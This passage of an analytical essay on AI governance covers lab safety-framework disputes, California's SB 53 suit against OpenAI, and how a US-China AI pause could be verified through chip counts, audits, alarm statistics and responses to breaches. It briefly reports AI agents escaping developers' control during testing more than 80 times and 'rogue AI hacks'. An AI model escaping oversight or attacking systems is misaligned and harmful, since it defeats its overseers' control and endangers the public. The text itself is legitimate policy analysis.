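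The timing also weakens OpenAI's answer, because OpenAI issued its clarification with the model and so gave others no chance to object beforehand. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, although a court need not treat a framework under SB 53 the same way. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, stressed that the law requires little, since a company can choose its own plan and change it, as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

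California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, declined to say in February whether his office was investigating the allegation, which remains unproven. He sued OpenAI in November, but over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the July attack. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had earlier opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it.

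The suit offers another way for a company's policy to gain legal force. The attorney general's office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict control while failing to follow its own internal policies. If a court agrees, the company could be liable for misleading people even where no law required it to make the promise. The complaint also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI answers that the state is singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK reported on the case in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

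Part of the complaint is closer to the first view than the second. Bonta argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments, an objection that would apply even if OpenAI had never promised to be careful.

Enforcing published promises rewards companies for promising less. A developer with a modest framework is safer from prosecution than one with an ambitious framework that it sometimes fails to meet. Companies can also put their ambitions in a different document. Anthropic, for example, says it deals with SB 53's requirements in separate compliance frameworks, not in the RSP. A legal minimum for the frameworks' content would reduce this incentive, though lawmakers would then have to decide what counts as safe enough.

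### Verdicts under the three views

On the third view, an act in this table counts as defection only if it helps a company or its country gain a decisive lead before rivals can respond.

| Act | First view: private gain at the group's expense | Second view: breach of an accepted rule | Third view: a shift in power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs continue after the 2023 letter | No, they were already racing | No, they had accepted no pause | No |
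| Musk signs the letter and founds xAI | Yes, if he gains and the added danger outweighs the benefits | No, the joint pause never began | No |
| Google publishes safety details late | Yes, if it gains and others lose more | Doubtful, as the Seoul text set no deadline | No |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Depends on whether pausing alone would make the world safer | No under the RSP, arguable under the Seoul commitments | No, unless it leads to a breakout |
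| A company ends its own training pause | Possibly, even if it met its conditions | No, if it met its conditions | Only if the resumed work produces a breakout |
| A company refuses the evaluators it promised | Yes, if it gains and the added risk costs others more | Yes, unless the terms of its pledge allow it | Only if refusal hides a breakout |
| A signatory of the White House accord keeps weak controls | Yes, if it saves money or time and others lose more | Probably, but "robust" is hard to apply | Only if weak controls speed up a breakout |
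| OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex without the disputed safeguards | Yes, if it gains and the added risk costs others more | Yes on the Midas Project's reading; no if OpenAI is right about both the wording and the model | No |

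## How a hidden violation is told from an error or a false alarm

OpenAI and the Midas Project agreed on which model OpenAI had released and disagreed about what its framework required. With a secret training run, the argument would start earlier, because the accusing government would first have to show that the run took place. It would face three separate questions:

1. Did the conduct occur?
2. Was it a breach?
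3. Was it deliberate?

Suppose satellite images show an undeclared building in a desert with rows of large cooling units. If it houses a bitcoin mine, the alarm is false. If it houses 5,000 AI chips used to serve customers, its owner has broken a duty to declare large clusters but not a ban on training. If a company is training a forbidden model there without its government's knowledge, the government may have breached the agreement, depending on its terms, but it did not intend to cheat.

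None of the three views of defection strictly requires an answer to the third question. Intent matters more in deciding how to respond, because a government that made a mistake will usually correct it when told.

### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | What a government admits to owning | Whatever it left out |
| Chip counts | Whether declared chips are where the records place them | Chips that never entered the records |
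| Data-centre audits | What the chips in a building are doing | Activity elsewhere or between visits |
| Satellite images and power data | Large buildings, cooling equipment and heavy electricity use | Whether the chips are training a model or serving customers |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Plans, orders and intentions | Whether the witness is honest and well informed |

Declarations are useful even though a government can lie in them, because they commit it to a version of events that others can check. If chip factories sold a country 100,000 chips and it declares 90,000, someone has to account for the other 10,000. They may have broken or been resold, a clerk may have miscounted, or the government may have hidden them. Self-reporting is no substitute for outside oversight, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), which also recommends audit trails that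 are hard to falsify.

Audits come closest to showing whether chips are doing forbidden work, but they can miss violations. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, says in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that if auditors come once a month, a company has a month to do as it likes after they leave. He adds that its staff might pass off dangerous training as harmless safety research, and only an expert would recognise the deception. He would rather have research data centres publish logs of their activity as it happens, so that rival companies and governments can watch.

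Insiders are often the best source on intent. Western governments learned much of what they knew about Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons enterprise, from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes and defected to Britain in 1989. Satellites could photograph the institutes but could not show what the scientists inside had been told to make. By the time Pasechnik defected, the Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for 14 years. A rival in an AI race may have only months to respond, so waiting for a defector is a poor plan.

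Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* proposes combining intelligence, whistleblowers and audits, because each has different gaps. A government hiding a cluster would then have to keep it out of the sales records, disguise its electricity use and keep its engineers quiet.

### How much computing power could stay hidden

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China hold back superintelligence until 2040. The paper presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. The scenario contains the most detailed public estimates of what a violator could hide.

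Three figures are easy to confuse. Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress sits in large data centres owned by big companies, which governments could declare. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, estimates that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The third figure concerns deliberate cheating. The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power before the United States had "unambiguous evidence of violation", according to a comment quoting it under *Additional research for Plan A*, a post by a member of the project. This range is an 80% confidence interval and assumes that China starts a year before the deal and that both governments are competent.

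In the main text's version, each side is confident by the end of the first year that the other is hiding no more than about 1%. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes the steps. Companies that bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents declare them first, followed by every company with more than about 2,800. About 1% of sales can't be traced to a final location. Analysts find half of those chips through satellite imagery, and governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who hands in the rest. Because this is a story, it illustrates a method but doesn't show that the method works.

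A small percentage can still be a large number of chips. The comment gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a covert project. At 40% of full speed, that many chips would reach MIRI's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 minutes. That many H100s would draw about a gigawatt before cooling, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, though newer chips need less power for the same work. In the case Kokotajlo's team studied most closely, the Chinese government hides smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric power station, where heavy electrical equipment would attract less attention.

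Plan A tolerates hidden chips because it doesn't try to keep every country below a fixed level. Its declared projects have about a hundred times as much computing power as the hidden chips, and Kokotajlo expects them to stay ahead of any secret project for at least a few years. Under a halt such as MIRI proposes, there would be no declared projects to stay ahead, so the same chips could defeat the agreement.

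Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks a covert project could reach superintelligence in two years should expect today's largest projects to get there in months. That is a good reason to worry about an open race, but it is less reassuring about a pause. In Plan A, the declared projects stop improving from 2035, so a covert project no longer has to outrun them and only has to reach superintelligence. Alexander reports an estimate that this would take more than a decade, and cites it as one reason to complete the plan's work within a decade or two. A covert project that began with the deal in 2029 would have had 11 years by 2040.

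These estimates are uncertain. *Additional research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario, and that further work could significantly improve the analysis.

### Whether anyone can verify an AI agreement

David Sacks, a leading AI adviser to President Trump, rejects this approach entirely. In Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), he contrasts AI with Cold War nuclear agreements, saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify". He concludes that the United States should not hand China "the whole ball game".

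The research is more favourable to verification. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes pessimistic technical and political assumptions and still finds that states could probably verify many agreements without speculative technology. They could verify some with existing hardware, while others would need major investment. Rules on AI development in data centres appear verifiable within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Kokotajlo's team estimates that the initial equipment would cost single-digit billions of dollars.

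Sacks has a point if he means that the United States could not verify a cap today, since it has no inspectors or monitoring equipment in Chinese data centres. His claim is much weaker as a claim that a cap could never be verified. It also makes for poor policy, because a government that accepts it will not fund the equipment that could disprove it. He may also be asking for too much certainty. With Gan's payoffs, a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time is enough to deter one.

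Chinese and Western researchers are working on the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how to turn broad goals into claims that someone can check. They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. These might produce evidence such as an auditor's report, a cryptographic proof about a training run or readings from a sensor installed in a data centre. They caution that the mechanisms differ in maturity and need further testing, so their answer to Sacks is a research programme rather than a finished system.

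#### Inspections and secrets

A harder objection is that governments may refuse verification even when it works, because inspections expose other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe make this point about dual-use technology, and Vaynman and the political scientist Andrew Coe argue that the same problem makes arms control rare in general. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies their argument to AI. To check that a training run stayed below a cap, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. The answers could also reveal how quickly the country can mobilise computing power and which sites do military work. Scher and colleagues also concede that verification under their draft could leak sensitive information.

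Cryptography may reduce the problem. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong writes for Tsinghua University that developers can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. Daley accepts that such methods can limit what a particular proof discloses, but notes that researchers have measured and reduced leakage in only six narrow tasks. He considers it conjecture that the methods would hold up against a hostile state. Outsiders can also draw inferences by combining a harmless-looking record with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity data, and AI is making this easier.

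Daley fears a vicious circle in which a government worried about spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which revive the worry about spying. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven, because seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept rather than a seismological calculation, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

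### What an alarm is worth

An alarm from a good detector can still be about as likely to be false as true. This would happen, for example, if 5% of suspicious sites hid a violation and a monitoring system raised an alarm at 90% of those sites and 5% of the others. These numbers are invented.

Out of 1,000 such sites, 50 hide a violation and the system catches 45 of them. It also raises about 47 false alarms at the 950 innocent sites. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is true:

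(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 49%

If a second, independent system with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the chance rises to about 94%. "Independent" means that, whether or not the site is innocent, an error by one system doesn't make an error by the other more likely.

Real systems often don't meet this condition. A heat sensor on a satellite and a meter on the power grid would both react to a new data centre that only serves customers. Two intelligence agencies may unknowingly rely on the same informant. If half of the first system's false alarms have a cause that also sets off the second, the chance of a violation when both go off is 62% instead of 94%. A chip count and a whistleblower make a better pair than two heat sensors because they are less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

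How likely an official thought a violation was before an alarm matters as much as the equipment. An official who thinks only 1% of such sites hide a violation should put the chance at 15% after one alarm, while one who starts at 20% should put it at 82%. Both are reasoning correctly from the same evidence, so they may disagree about an alarm because they differ in how far they trust the rival.

#### How sure a government should be before it restarts

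Gan's payoffs can show how sure a government should be that its rival is breaking out before abandoning a pause. If the government restarts openly, the rival will do the same, and both get 1.0 whether or not the rival was cheating. If it waits, it gets 0.6 if the rival is breaking out and 2.5 if the alarm was false. Waiting is therefore better unless the government is more than 79% sure.

A single alarm makes a violation 49% likely, which is well below the threshold for restarting development. Two alarms are enough if they are independent, but not if they often share a cause. The threshold depends on how bad it would be to lose the race. A government that rated losing at −5 instead of 0.6 would restart after a single alarm, because its threshold would be 20%. Such a government is dangerous to make an agreement with even if it is honest, because it would end the pause over an alarm that is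 about as likely to be false as real.

### Why strict retaliation breaks down

A government might try to deter cheating by threatening to end the pause for good after any violation. Abraham and colleagues' repeated game relies on such a threat, which works as long as nobody makes a mistake. But if each of two countries has a 5% chance every month of setting off a false alarm, there is a 91% chance of at least one within two years, so the pause would probably end even if both countries complied perfectly.

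A milder rule, tit for tat, copies the other side's last move. It also does badly when errors occur. If country A mistakenly appears to cheat, country B retaliates in the next round, A retaliates in turn, and the two keep taking turns punishing each other until another error interrupts them.

Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber tested how people handle such errors in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012). They had 384 participants play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. Cooperating cost a player something and gave the partner between 1.5 and 4 times that amount, depending on the session. After each round there was a 7 in 8 chance of another. In the main sessions, each player's choice had a 1 in 8 chance of being reversed by the computer, and players could see what their partner had done but not what they had intended.

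With errors that common, two players who both try to cooperate will see at least one defection in 23% of rounds. A player who never forgave would give up on a fully cooperative partner after about four rounds on average, in a game that lasts eight.

Participants cooperated about a third of the time when the benefit was only 1.5 times the cost, too little to make cooperation an equilibrium, and about 60% of the time at the two highest benefits. Where cooperation was an equilibrium, the successful strategies were lenient, meaning they did not retaliate after the first defection. Many were also forgiving, meaning they went back to cooperating after a punishment.

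This laboratory evidence supports giving an accused country the benefit of the doubt over small matters, but it is weaker evidence about a possible breakout. A player who ignored one real betrayal lost a small sum and could respond in the next round, while a government that ignores a breakout may not get another chance to respond. Leniency makes sense when the time available to respond is long compared with the time needed to investigate.

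### Whether most violations are mistakes

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, in *On Compliance* (1993), argue that governments seldom break treaties through calculated cheating. They attribute most noncompliance to ambiguous wording, governments' limited capacity, and the time it takes to change an economy or a bureaucracy. They prefer clearer rules, technical help and discussion to sanctions, which they consider costly and rarely suited to the problem.

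An AI agreement would give governments many chances to fail in these ways. For instance, honest officials could disagree about what counts as a "dramatic" saving of computation under MIRI's draft, or a government might be unable to find inspectors who understand frontier training. The six Soviet violations of the INF Treaty, which Hafemeister attributes mostly to sloppiness and procedural disputes, fit the argument well.

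George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance is high largely because many treaties ask governments to do little that they would not have done anyway. They call an agreement deep if it requires a large departure from what governments would have done without it. Deeper agreements create more temptation to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement, and the good record of shallow agreements is little evidence of how governments would behave under deeper ones.

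The reply is more relevant to a pause, which would be about as deep as agreements get. The incident channel between the United States and China is shallow, so even a perfect record of using it would be little evidence of whether either government would keep to a cap. But Chayes and Chayes may still be right about most individual violations of a deep agreement. A late declaration is probably a mistake, even when a hidden cluster of a million chips is not. Inspectors should therefore start from different assumptions about the two, which the Bayes calculation allows.

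### Findings with degrees of certainty

American governments have long graded their accusations by how certain they were. In January 1984 President Reagan reported to Congress that the Krasnoyarsk radar "almost certainly" violated the ABM Treaty. A year later, with more evidence, he called it a violation. Other findings in those years described violations as "likely" or "probable", and some rested on evidence that officials called ambiguous. The State Department's annual report on whether countries are keeping their arms control agreements separates violations from compliance concerns.

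One of the "likely" findings shows why the grades matter. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the 150-kiloton limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Seismologists estimated the size of an explosion from the strength of its shock waves, based on experience at the Nevada test site. The rock beneath the main Soviet site carries those waves more efficiently, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an American one of the same size. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with the limit. The detectors had worked, but the error came from converting their readings into kilotons. An AI inspector would similarly have to convert a building's electricity use into an estimate of a training run's FLOP.

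The State Department distinguished established violations from a possible one in its January 2023 report to Congress on New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons. It found Russia in noncompliance for refusing inspections and meetings of the treaty's commission. Without inspections, it could not confirm that Russia had stayed within the limit on deployed warheads. It thought Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number for part of 2022, but said this was "not a determination of noncompliance".

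An AI agreement could use the same approach. If a country refused inspectors access to a suspicious building, the refusal would be a breach that anyone could confirm, even if what was inside remained unknown. This would help an accuser who cannot prove the hidden conduct and give an innocent country a strong reason to let inspectors in.

### From a finding to a response

In *After Detection—What?* (1961), the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that detecting violations is not enough to deter them, because a government tempted to cheat also considers what will happen after it is caught. It may expect a democratic rival to argue over the evidence or avoid the burden of responding. Britain and France knew that Germany was rearming in breach of the Treaty of Versailles well before Hitler announced it in March 1935. Three months later, Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany a navy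 35% the size of Britain's.

Responses can also be slow when the evidence is good. In 2013, American officials raised concerns with Moscow about a new Russian cruise missile, and in 2014 they declared it a violation of the INF Treaty. Russia denied the violation, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. In Gan's model of an AI pause, the response window at the start is 12 months.

Governments could save time by agreeing beforehand which response fits which finding. The table below matches responses to both the size of the breach and the certainty of the evidence. The percentages come from the invented example above.

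| Evidence | If only a small breach is possible | If a breakout is possible |
|---|---|---|
| One unexplained alarm (49%) | Ask for an explanation | Demand access within days and prepare to restart |
| Two alarms that may share a cause (62%) | Inspect the site | Inspect at once and have the disputed chips switched off meanwhile |
| Refusal of access | Declare the refusal a breach and suspend some benefits | Suspend parts of the agreement and set a short deadline |
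| Independent evidence that agrees (94%) | Require correction and add monitoring | Suspend the pause and restart |

The lower steps require a place for officials to talk. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing body with technical subgroups and a procedure for consultation and review after an incident. Such a body could deal with a misplaced shipment of chips before presidents had to get involved. Daley adds that detection has to happen during training, because once a developer has finished and copied a forbidden model, inspectors can report the breach but not prevent it. He suggests extra inspections or the loss of market access as intermediate penalties.

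Plan A is much more specific about the most severe response. Each country could destroy the other's new data centres if the deal collapsed. Chips might stop working unless the rival kept sending them a code, or each country might build its new data centres where the rival could seize them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Kokotajlo intends this as a last resort in which countries lose hardware instead of lives.

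In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic on the forum LessWrong objects that the plan has no agreed procedure for settling disputes short of that. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while in use. Chinese regulators consider the work acceptable, American regulators want it banned, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree. Better monitoring would not help, because everyone can see what the company did and the dispute is only about whether to forbid it. The critic adds that radar gives a clear signal of a nuclear launch, whereas a dangerous advance in AI might be apparent only to a panel of experts who often disagree.

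In a reply under the post, one of the scenario's creators defends the loose arrangement as an improvement on the present and welcomes better proposals. That is fair, but a threat to destroy data centres makes the missing procedure more urgent. A government can withdraw a mistaken demand for an inspection and apologise, but if it destroys a rival's data centres over a false alarm, it should expect the rival to destroy its data centres in return.
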